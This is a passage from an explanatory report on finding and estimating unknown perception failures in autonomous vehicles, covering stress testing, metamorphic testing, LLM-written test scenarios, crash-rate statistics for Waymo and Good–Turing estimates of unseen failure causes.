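4. The program scores the step. A disturbance *a* scores log p(a), the logarithm of its probability, a failure scores zero, and reaching the end of the scene without a failure brings a large penalty.
5. A search algorithm uses the total score to decide which sequences to try next, and the loop starts again.

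The logarithms make the highest total belong to the most probable failing sequence, because

log p(a₁) + … + log p(aₜ) = log [p(a₁) × … × p(aₜ)]

The product is the probability of the whole sequence only if the disturbances at different moments are independent.

Delecki and colleagues ran up to 2,000 trials on each of 123 clear-weather scenes from the nuScenes dataset. They counted a failure when the tracker lost a vehicle or placed it more than 2 metres from its true position, or when even the best of five predicted paths ended more than 15 metres off. They excluded failures that also occurred without rain. With added rain of 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, the search found a failure in 51.2% of the scenes, while random choices with the same number of trials found one in 25.1%. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. The search took 90 minutes per scene and random choice took 60,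 so extra computing time may explain part of the advantage. An attack that deletes the points most important to the detector caused failures in 69.1% of the scenes, but only by removing so many points from the affected vehicles that Delecki and colleagues consider such disturbances unlikely on the road.

Each new condition the search finds is a sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. The search returns it as rain rates and seeds, so an engineer has to replay the sequence to work out why the system failed. In a smaller experiment, removing 15 points from a car at a single moment turned its detected heading by almost 180 degrees, so the predictor forecast that the car would move in the wrong direction. An engineer could describe this as "a gap at the front of a turning car", which would cover many causes besides rain.

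In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, and collisions that no driver could have avoided. When they added knowledge about driving to the score, they found a wider range of failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that saves time by detecting near misses in ordinary simulated drives and making small changes to those moments, many of which then become failures.

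### Altered pictures with an unchanged answer

The rain experiment needed labels because the program had to know where the vehicles really were. *Metamorphic testing* does without labels by comparing a system's answers with each other. Testers choose an alteration T that should leave the right answer unchanged and flag every picture x for which

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| > τ

Here f(x) is the system's answer, such as a steering angle, and τ is the largest difference tolerated. Other alterations should change the answer in a predictable way. For example, mirroring the picture should reverse the steering angle. DeepRoad, an early example from 2018 cited in *SimFusion* (2026), creates altered road scenes with a pair of neural networks trained against each other.

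In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 artificial disturbances to a recording of a drive along a city street. They compared a camera-based network's steering angles and a LiDAR system's detections with each system's output on the undisturbed recording, so nobody had to label anything. They then applied the disturbances that a computer could generate in real time to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove down the same street at 20 km/h.

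| Disturbance | Average effect on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops (camera) | Mean squared change in steering of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest strength |
| High-pass filter, which keeps mainly fine detail (camera) | Mean squared change in steering of 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest strength |
| Random removal of points (LiDAR) | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route at the highest strength |
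| Impulse noise (LiDAR) | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three strengths |

The comparison on recordings predicted poorly which disturbances would be dangerous. On the road, a steering error moves the car and changes the next picture, so small errors can build up. With the LiDAR system, parked cars sometimes vanished for a moment and reappeared. An average over all frames barely shows this. Individual results may be partly due to chance, because the team had only 119 runs for more than 50 disturbances. But the mismatch appears for both sensors and many of the disturbances.

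A detector that misses a pedestrian both with and without the disturbance still passes a metamorphic test, because its answer hasn't changed. The test can also flag an improvement, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where invisible noise helped the detector find a car it had missed. Because testers write the alteration themselves, they already know the condition they are testing, but they can discover an unexpected weakness and which pictures expose it.

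### Scenarios written by language models

Language models learn from descriptions of far more situations than one team of engineers has met. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* uses two such models on a laptop to write tests for a simulated robot with a seven-beam LiDAR. The robot must visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room without hitting obstacles. One model writes layouts in batches of four, each with a short description, and revises them after the other criticises them. The simulator then runs each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the program prompts the first model for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for layouts unlike the recent ones.

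The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with two random sets of the same size. The robot succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of runs on the random sets, and less often on the models' layouts. In the worst layout, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it collided 89 times in 50 runs. But the models usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and occasionally exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random sets varied both numbers. The models' layouts may therefore have been harder mainly because they were more crowded. A random set with the same numbers of obstacles and tiles would have shown how much the models' placement added to the difficulty.

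Any layout in which the robot breaks its safety limits counts as a new condition in this framework. People then group the descriptions by theme and name the condition, such as "dense clusters near the starting point". The simulator contains only obstacles and tiles, so every new condition is an arrangement of these.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies the idea to autonomous driving. A language model refines test cases for perception failures in a traffic simulator. The simulator has no sensors or detector, so the testers corrupt the positions it passes to the driving software. This can show how the software responds when a vehicle is missing from the list it receives, but not what would make a real detector miss that vehicle.

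### Failures that known conditions do not explain

Recordings of real drives can contain conditions that no programmer put there. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) look for such conditions among failures that the known conditions do not explain. They describe the known conditions with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A table for each effect gives its probability under every combination of its causes.

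In their case study, experts drew such a diagram for a LiDAR detector. Weather affects the road surface and the light, and these affect reflections. A vehicle is more likely to be missed because of reflections, because something hides it (occlusion) or because part of it lies outside the view (truncation). The team filled in the tables by counting in a training set of 80% of the data:

P(missed | conditions) = missed vehicles under these conditions ÷ all vehicles under these conditions

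For each vehicle in the other 20%, they looked up the probability of the actual outcome, a detection or a miss, and calculated a *p-value*, roughly the share of training records whose outcome was at least as improbable. A record with a p-value of 5% or less counts as surprising, and a scene goes to the experts if more than 5% of its records are surprising.

Suppose the table gives a fully visible car on a dry road a 1% chance of being missed, and only 2% of the training records had outcomes that improbable. A miss then has a p-value of about 0.02. Three such misses are enough to flag a scene with 40 vehicles, but one is enough in a scene with ten, so a single chance miss can send a small scene to the experts.

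The experts look at each flagged scene and either put the failure down to chance or name a condition that might explain it. The team adds this condition to the diagram, fills in the tables again and counts the flagged scenes. If there are fewer than before, the new condition explains some of the surprising results.

The data came from a car with four LiDARs on its roof, driven mostly on European highways. On average, the test flagged 3.68% of scenes. The experts examined 62 scenes flagged for unexplained misses and could name a possible condition in 33 of them. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, the type of road seven times and cars loaded on a trailer five times. They also found eight labelling errors, so some of the misses may not have been real. The team tested three of the suggestions for which it already had labels.

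| Added cause | Effect | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban road | Misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle parked, stopped or moving | Misses | +29.0% | Rejected |

The increases are reassuring because they show that adding a cause does not automatically reduce the number of flagged scenes. The result for road type was inconclusive because only 863 data points came from urban roads, compared with 199,645 from highways.

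The diagram lacked traffic density, but Adee and colleagues mention it in their introduction as a possible influence on LiDAR, and their data already included a label for it. Cars on a trailer are closer to what a safety engineer hopes to find, because few people would think of a vehicle carrying other vehicles as a problem for a detector. But nobody had labelled them, so the team couldn't test whether they explained the misses. The method can show where to look, but an expert has to recognise the condition and somebody has to label it.

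The test can also miss a rare condition. Adee and colleagues divided their data at random, so similar rare scenes can end up in both the training and test parts, and failures in the training part then make those in the test part look less surprising. They acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the random division many times. They also warn that a condition that passes the test may only accompany the real cause. Dense traffic, for example, might coincide with something else that makes the LiDAR miss vehicles.

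### Could any of these methods find confetti?

A simulator can vary only what its programmers represented. If it has settings for sun height, coat colour and road wetness, a search may find that the perception system misses a pale coat when the sun is low and the road is wet, a combination of three factors that pairwise testing can miss. The search won't find failures caused by confetti if the simulator has neither confetti nor anything that affects the sensor in the same way.

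Delecki and colleagues' rain model might seem close enough, since it also removes laser points and adds reflections from particles in the air. But a search for the most probable failure depends on the probabilities it starts with. In their smaller experiment, each point on the target vehicle disappears independently with a probability of 0.1. If the target were a pedestrian with 100 points, the probability of losing exactly 80 would be

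[100! ÷ (80! × 20!)] × 0.1⁸⁰ × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁶¹

Real confetti flies in clouds, so when one point disappears, its neighbours probably disappear too. This model doesn't account for that, so a search using it would favour almost any other failure over a cloud that hides four-fifths of a pedestrian. A better model would account for it, but only someone who had already thought of clouds of solid pieces would have a reason to build one.

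Metamorphic testing could lead an engineer to confetti by way of a similar disturbance. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 72 disturbances, which included artificial snowflakes but not confetti. The snowflakes changed the steering angle more than any other camera disturbance, and the car completed the route only when they were at their lowest strength. An engineer who asks what else puts pale pieces in front of a camera might well think of confetti.

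A language model might suggest confetti directly, since descriptions of parades are common in text. But the agentic framework would probably not use the suggestion, because its layouts must follow a fixed format and a checking program treats any additional field as an error. A team using such a framework should save the rejected suggestions and have someone read them, since they may include factors the simulator lacks.

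A team can also search systematically beyond a list. *Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) proposes making a table of known objects and known properties and examining the empty cells, where nobody has yet associated the property with the object. The proposal comes from work on decision-making in general, not perception. If a team's table contained "paper" as litter on the road and "airborne" as a property of leaves, the empty cell for airborne paper would bring the team close to thinking of confetti. But a table of 200 objects and 50 properties would have 10,000 cells, most of them empty and uninteresting. And as Sinclair-Desgagné points out, the table can't be used to predict which new objects or properties will appear. Whether confetti is a new factor or a new combination therefore depends on the objects and properties the team starts with.

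Real data can include conditions that nobody has named, but the moments a test needs are rare. In the earlier invented example, confetti is in the air during one minute in 100,000, so a fleet would have to drive for about 1,700 hours, on average, to record one minute of it. Confetti coincides with a pedestrian in the car's path during only one minute in a million, and recording one such minute would take about 17,000 hours on average. The 123 scenes that Delecki and colleagues used add up to 41 minutes.

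Even if a car recorded the woman behind the confetti, Adee and colleagues' method would need a label showing that she was there. A person labelling the frames one at a time might overlook her too, though the frames before and after the gust would help. With the label, the test would flag the missed pedestrian, because such a miss is improbable on a dry road in daylight. An expert would then recognise the confetti at once in the camera picture, but in a point cloud it might look like random noise.

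### Simulated noise and real noise

A failure found with artificial rain or snow may not occur in real weather, and a system that copes with the artificial version may still fail in the real one. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the first result a false alarm and the second false confidence. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is more dangerous because the team believes it has tested a condition and stops looking for failures.

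In the on-road study, the measured effect of bad weather depended heavily on how the weather was simulated. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco used four models of snow in LiDAR data. On average across the different strengths, the system kept 35%, 43%, 89% and 96% of its original detections under the four models. Under three models of fog, it kept 77%, 88% and 95%. The strengths were not matched to a common measure of snowfall or visibility, so some of these differences reflect heavier or lighter weather. But if a tester reports only that the system "kept 96% of its detections in snow", that figure mainly reflects the choice of snow model.

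Detailed models can also be too slow for a moving car. Two of the snow models took more than 20 seconds on average to alter one point cloud, while the car allowed 0.2 seconds. The team therefore also wrote simpler versions, in which a laser point at distance d survives with the probability

P(d) = e^(−αd)

where α sets the strength of the weather. With α = 0.01 per metre, 67% of the points at 40 metres survive and 45% of those at 80 metres. The formula reproduces the loss of distant points, and the team added false reflections close to the sensor. It doesn't reproduce gusts or a film of water on the sensor.

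Artificial noise still appears to be useful. In the last part of the same study, training the camera-based network on disturbed pictures made it more robust in real rain and glare and with real dirt on the windscreen. However, each test consisted of only three runs per network. The real conditions also had counterparts among the artificial ones, so the results don't show how the network would perform in unrelated conditions.

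*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four test set-ups, using a small vehicle on an indoor track, to find out which differences between simulation and reality matter most. The same tests were repeated in each: a full simulation, a real vehicle with simulated sensor data, a real vehicle with virtual objects added to its real sensor data, and a fully real test. Differences in sensor data changed the driving more than differences in how the vehicle moved. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data came closest to reality. A tester could use this approach to add virtual confetti to a real camera's images, which would keep the camera's own noise but not reproduce the way real paper catches the light.

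It is unclear whether these results apply to full-size cars, and the wider literature doesn't settle the question. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 94% reported measuring or validating the gap between simulation and reality in some way. Only 61 combined different types of measure, such as the similarity of sensor data and the resulting driving behaviour, and even that doesn't show which discrepancy changed a test's result. A team can check a single discovery more directly. If a search in simulation suggests that flying paper hides pedestrians, the team can throw paper between a parked car and a dummy.

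### Does covering the network find its faults?

None of these searches has a natural end, so testers would like a measure of how thoroughly they have tested. Programmers count the lines of code that their tests have run, because an error in a line that never ran cannot show up. *Neuron coverage* applies the same idea to the neurons of a network, the small units whose activity makes up its computation:

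neuron coverage = neurons whose activity exceeded a threshold in at least one test ÷ all neurons

Generating pictures until every neuron in a network has been activated may not help a team find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated pictures to increase coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural pictures.

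The comparison with code also fails because a programming error usually sits in particular lines, while a network's answer depends on the activity of many neurons together. In principle, two pictures could cover an entire network if each activated a different half, but still leave nearly every combination of activity untested. A detector may miss the woman behind the confetti even though ordinary street scenes have already activated every neuron involved.

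Mintun and colleagues' distance measure used the activity inside a network to predict errors, but it differs from neuron coverage and requires examples of each corruption. Testers have no activity to measure for a disturbance that nobody has recorded or simulated, so an assessor should not accept full neuron coverage as a reason to stop searching.

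## Estimating how much has not been seen

After searching for unlisted conditions, a manufacturer still has to judge how much risk comes from the ones it missed. ISO devotes a clause to evaluating this residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. The manufacturer starts with its acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics. It then sets a *validation target*, a value it can use to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. The target depends on the market and the operating scenarios, and one criterion may need several targets.

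Testers could require a vehicle to drive a set distance without any failure, which they can check without a list of conditions. But serious failures are rare, so the distance has to be very long.

### How far is far enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated this distance for deaths. Their human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate on American roads. The zero-failure bound used earlier for rain recordings also works for miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive

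n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.9957 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the same reasoning would require about 435 million miles.

This only shows that the rate is below a limit, and measuring the rate itself takes much longer. Estimating it to within 20%, again at 95% confidence, requires observing about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to observe that many. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

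Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, uses a similar rule. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he recommends testing for three to ten times the distance expected between critical mishaps. For one mishap in 100 million miles, he uses the factor of ten to get a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The factor of three matches the zero-failure bound, since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

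The figure of 275 million miles is less precise than it looks. Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock count deaths, although one crash can kill several people. In the figures it cites, 35,091 people died in 32,166 crashes, so counting crashes would lower the human rate by about 8% and raise the required distance to about 300 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, points out that a fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate should also count vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so this change would raise the human rate and shorten the required distance.

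### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has published the mileage needed to try this calculation on a real fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The company calculates the human rates from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. The last column of the table applies the zero-failure bound to each human rate.

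| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Miles without such a crash needed to rule out the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 14 million |
| Death (national rate, counting deaths) | 0.0109 | Not reported separately | – | 275 million |

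Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock's requirement is to drive that distance without a death, and Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

The result for serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three crashes instead of about 58. Such a small count could be partly luck, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 8.8, which would still be a reduction of about 85% if we take the human figure as exact. The count is also sensitive to missing information, and Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category when it can't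 obtain the police report in time.

The human figures come from public records and Waymo publishes its crash list, so others can check the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, but human drivers often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. After removing duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, they had 736 crashes from several companies, and they judged only 22% of these serious enough for a call to the police.

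Waymo's driverless cars had 64 serious crashes in about 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues calculate a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

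Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is far more favourable, at 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and types of crash, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for where in the city its cars drive. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the size of the advantage evidently depends on what the researchers count. The IIHS study also relies on Waymo's own mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs in a usable form, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

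The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and they often drove empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies to the second point that an airbag deploys whether or not anybody is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries. This is a good answer, although the empty cars could still explain a small part of the reduction in injuries.

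Critics disagree more about deaths. In Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman says the outcome will remain unknown for about a billion miles, and that an honest company would say its record looks good but isn't final. Impact NYC, quoted by Miller (2026), claims that Waymo's cars have a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars, but Miller rejects the claim. Waymo's latest figures include only about three serious crashes, so reclassifying one crash or choosing another group of human drivers can change any such comparison considerably.

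Even a perfect crash record would not show the manufacturer of a camera-based detector how often the detector failed, because the record covers the whole service. LiDAR may detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses, and remote staff help the car in confusing situations.

### The chance of a new cause

Perception failures are more common than crashes, so engineers can learn from them sooner. Suppose a fleet records every case in which its detector misses a pedestrian for longer than a set time, and engineers find the cause of each. They can then estimate how likely the next failure is to have a cause they haven't seen before, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It is now called the *Good–Turing estimate*:

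probability that the next failure has a new cause ≈ n₁ ÷ N

The estimated chance that the next failure will have a cause not seen before is n₁ ÷ N, where N is the number of failures so far and n₁ is the number of causes that have occurred exactly once. If engineers have recorded 400 failures and 60 of the causes have occurred only once, the estimate is 60 ÷ 400, or 15%.

This works because the next failure is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 400 and treated as if it hadn't happened yet. The picked failure's cause would be new only if none of the other 399 failures had the same cause, which is true of 60 of the 400. The only difference is that the next failure follows 400 failures instead of 399.

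The algebra is also short. Suppose cause i is responsible for a share pᵢ of all failures, and failures are independent. The probability that cause i doesn't appear in N failures but does appear in the next one is

pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^N

The probability that it appears exactly once in N failures is N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Dividing this by N gives

pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

which is almost the same as the first expression. Adding up over all causes gives the estimate. The engineers don't need to know any of the shares or how many causes exist. Equally, they don't learn how many causes they have missed. The 15% could come from ten unseen causes or from 100,000.

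The estimate has a margin of error, which also depends on n₂, the number of causes that have occurred exactly twice:

standard error ≈ √[n₁ × (1 − n₁/N) + 2 × n₂] ÷ N

If 25 causes have occurred twice, the standard error is √(51 + 50) ÷ 400, or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% range is roughly 10 to 20%.

To turn this into a residual risk, the engineers need the overall failure rate. Suppose the 400 failures happened over 40 million km, or one per 100,000 km. Failures with a new cause then occur at a rate of about 0.15 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per km, or one per 670,000 km or so. This is also the rate that would remain if the engineers repaired every known cause perfectly and introduced no new ones. It counts all failures equally, so if the unseen causes tend to be more dangerous than the known ones, they account for more than 15% of the risk.

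The estimate depends on how engineers name the causes. One team might record "confetti", "leaves" and "packaging" as three causes, each seen once, while another records one cause, "solid pieces in the air", seen three times. The second team gets a lower estimate from the same failures. If such merging left only 20 causes seen once, the estimate would fall from 15% to 5%. Causes should be grouped only when the same repair fixes them. If training on leaves doesn't also fix the failures in confetti, counting the two together hides a risk. The team should set the rules for naming causes before it counts, because otherwise it can lower its estimate by choosing broader names.

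The failures must also be independent, like the rain recordings, and representative of the road. Thirty failures from one dust storm would wrongly make dust look well explored. Failures found by a search program don't qualify, because the program looks for them in conditions that might rarely occur on the road. A detector's misses enter the count only if somebody notices them, so a cause that no sensor or person recognises never appears in n₁ or N.

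Repairs also complicate the count. If a team repairs each cause as soon as it appears, every cause will have occurred exactly once, and the estimate will be 100% even if nothing is left to find. The team can avoid this by counting failures of a single, unchanged software version, or by replaying later recordings on the old version to see which failures would have come back.

### Ten causes or a hundred thousand

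Two detectors can fail equally often, yet fixing the failures found in testing may improve one much more than the other. Koopman illustrates this with fleets that meet one unsafe surprise per million miles and drive a billion miles in testing. In his first example, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The fleet meets each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers fix them all. In his second example, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The fleet meets only 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million to only 1.01 million miles.

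The contrast is sharper when there are fewer causes and the test is shorter. Suppose two fleets each drive 100 million miles with unchanged software and encounter about 100 surprises. Their engineers then fix every cause they have seen.

| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of causes, all equally rare | 10 | 100,000 |
| Distance between surprises before repair | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
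| Distance between occurrences of one cause | 10 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Causes found in 100 million miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Share of risk removed by repair | Nearly all | About 0.1% |
| Good–Turing estimate before repair | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |

The second team has done about ten times as many repairs, but its cars still have an unexpected failure every 1.001 million miles. Before the repairs, the fleets' failure rates were indistinguishable, but their Good–Turing estimates differed because each cause had appeared about ten times in the first fleet, while almost every cause had appeared only once in the second. A team that records the cause of each failure can therefore find out early whether it is in the second team's position.

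The second fleet's causes have what statisticians call a *long tail* or *heavy tail*, meaning that many individually rare events together account for much of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. In his view, the car also has to detect when it has encountered something unexpected and stay safe.

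Real causes are unlikely to be equally rare, and one of Koopman's slide headings raises a heavy tail in the real world as a question. A typical detector probably has some common weaknesses, which engineers remove early, and many rare ones. Repairs then bring large gains at first and small ones later, so extrapolating from the first year's gains will overestimate the second year's.

The example also assumes that each repair removes exactly one cause. This may be too pessimistic, because training on leaves might remove several causes at once. Mintun and colleagues found that training on one alteration can help against others that affect the network in a similar way. The assumption may also be too optimistic, because training intended to fix a rare case sometimes doesn't work, as Koopman notes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He suspects that this is harder to correct in end-to-end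 systems, which learn to drive directly from sensor data. He also stresses that many rare cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign looks much like a road worker holding one, but the car has to behave differently.

### When the mix of conditions changes

All these estimates assume that future driving will resemble past driving. Suppose a detector fails once in 10 million km in clear air and once in 1,000 km in dust, and let d be the share of driving in dust. Its overall failure rate per km is

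(1 − d) × 10⁻⁷ + d × 10⁻³

If dust makes up 0.01% of driving, the overall rate is about 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁷ = 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in 5 million km. If that share rises to 0.1%, perhaps because of a drought or an expansion into a desert region, the rate is about 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one failure in about 900,000 km. The detector now fails five and a half times as often, even though it hasn't changed and 99.9% of its driving is still in clear air.

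A team can recalculate the total before it enters the new region only if it knows the rates for both conditions, and the rate in dust may be less certain than the team thinks. In 10 million km of ordinary test driving, the detector would meet only 1,000 km of dust and fail there once on average. With exactly one failure, the 95% confidence interval for the rate in dust runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.6 × 10⁻³ per km, a range of more than two hundredfold. The team would do better to seek out dust, since a further 30,000 km in similar dust would produce about 30 failures and narrow the interval to roughly a third either side of the estimate.

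This is only possible if dust is on the list. For an unlisted condition, the team has no share of driving or failure rate to put into the formula. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't fill this gap, because it also describes a fixed mix of conditions. The 15% may be accurate for last year's roads and far too low after the fleet moves to a place with different weather, clothing and vehicles.

To address part of this problem, Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. In its current figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a citywide or national average would distort the comparison. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in the same way because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its cities also get little or no snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in it.

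In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Koopman warns that each software update or change of environment may invalidate the earlier miles. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones (2025) quotes in the same discussion, defends Kalra and Paddock's calculation but notes that it assumes neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo's total combines miles from all its software releases. The company says that most of them are recent and that dividing them up would weaken the statistics.

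This matters more for rarer outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and keeps each release for six weeks, so that each release covers 30 million miles. If a release causes no serious-injury crash, that is enough to rule out the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, which takes about 14 million miles. But 30 million miles is far too few to do the same for deaths. A manufacturer with a large fleet can therefore check each release for the more common outcomes, but for deaths it has to combine releases and argue that they are similar enough.

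### Can a good crash record replace a list?

Some people think that a good enough record makes a complete list of conditions unnecessary. Waymo argues that challenging situations occur regularly at its scale, and that its crash rates could not be so far below those of human drivers if its cars could not handle many of them. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) welcomed the IIHS study in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). GHSA wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of by one viral video, and says the pursuit of a perfect record should not keep a useful technology off the road.

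The argument is strong because a crash record includes conditions that nobody has listed. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 mph, their 271.3 million miles would have taken about 18 million hours. At the invented frequencies for confetti, about 180 of those hours would have been in confetti, including 18 with a pedestrian in the car's path. If confetti regularly led to collisions, the record would include them even if no tester had ever thought of confetti.

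Opponents reply that the record gives little information about places, weather or software that it doesn't cover. Koopman argues that more vehicles in more cities will meet more rare cases, and that a rare event can be severe enough to matter more than many common ones. He compares training data with lottery tickets. Someone who buys a million Powerball tickets will probably not win the grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million, and might conclude from the results that the prize doesn't exist. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he adds that an update with a major safety problem can end a good record.

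Both sides also appeal to medicine. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) reports physician Jonathan Slotkin's argument that Waymo's results resemble a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is clearly working. The article counters that the trends can't be trusted without billions of miles of data. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents the argument that a drug company can't avoid the rules for testing a cancer drug by saying that patients would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds the arguments on both sides compelling.

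The comparison with a trial fails in one respect, because a drug stays the same after the trial, whereas a robotaxi company keeps changing its software and the places where it operates. But the company can measure what happens in each new city, which weakens the opponents' case there. By June 2026, Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta but already reported 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which suggests that much of its performance carried over from the older cities. The evidence about severe crashes is weaker. Waymo had no crash with a serious injury in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet no better than they are would have had about a 15% chance of having none. Atlanta also has little snow, so the result doesn't show how Waymo would perform in a northern winter.

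An average can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen argue that lower overall risk isn't enough if more of it falls on vulnerable people. Waymo's published figures don't suggest such a shift, at least onto people outside cars, since injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians and 86% lower for cyclists. But the figures would not show a higher risk for a smaller group, such as pedestrians in unusual clothing, unless somebody recorded the clothing.

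The two sides of the dispute are partly answering different questions. A regulator can rely largely on the crash record to judge whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries in Phoenix, but an engineer deciding whether next month's detector can enter a city with snow and dust needs other evidence. Waymo itself decides whether a new release is safe enough by testing it against acceptance criteria beforehand, not by using the crash comparison.

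The crash record also becomes available only after people have been exposed to the risk. A company with hundreds of millions of miles of driving can at least check its earlier predictions against that record. A manufacturer about to release its first automated car has no such record, and it can't use Waymo's because its detector has different weaknesses. It has to estimate the residual risk from its own test drives and the failures they reveal, and keep testing the conditions it can name.

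## Detecting an unfamiliar condition while driving

When a car meets a condition that nobody listed, its computer may still be able to detect that the perception output has become unreliable. A *runtime monitor* is the component that checks for this during the drive. It has to raise an alarm early enough for the car to slow down or for a driver to take over, but it doesn't need to identify the condition.

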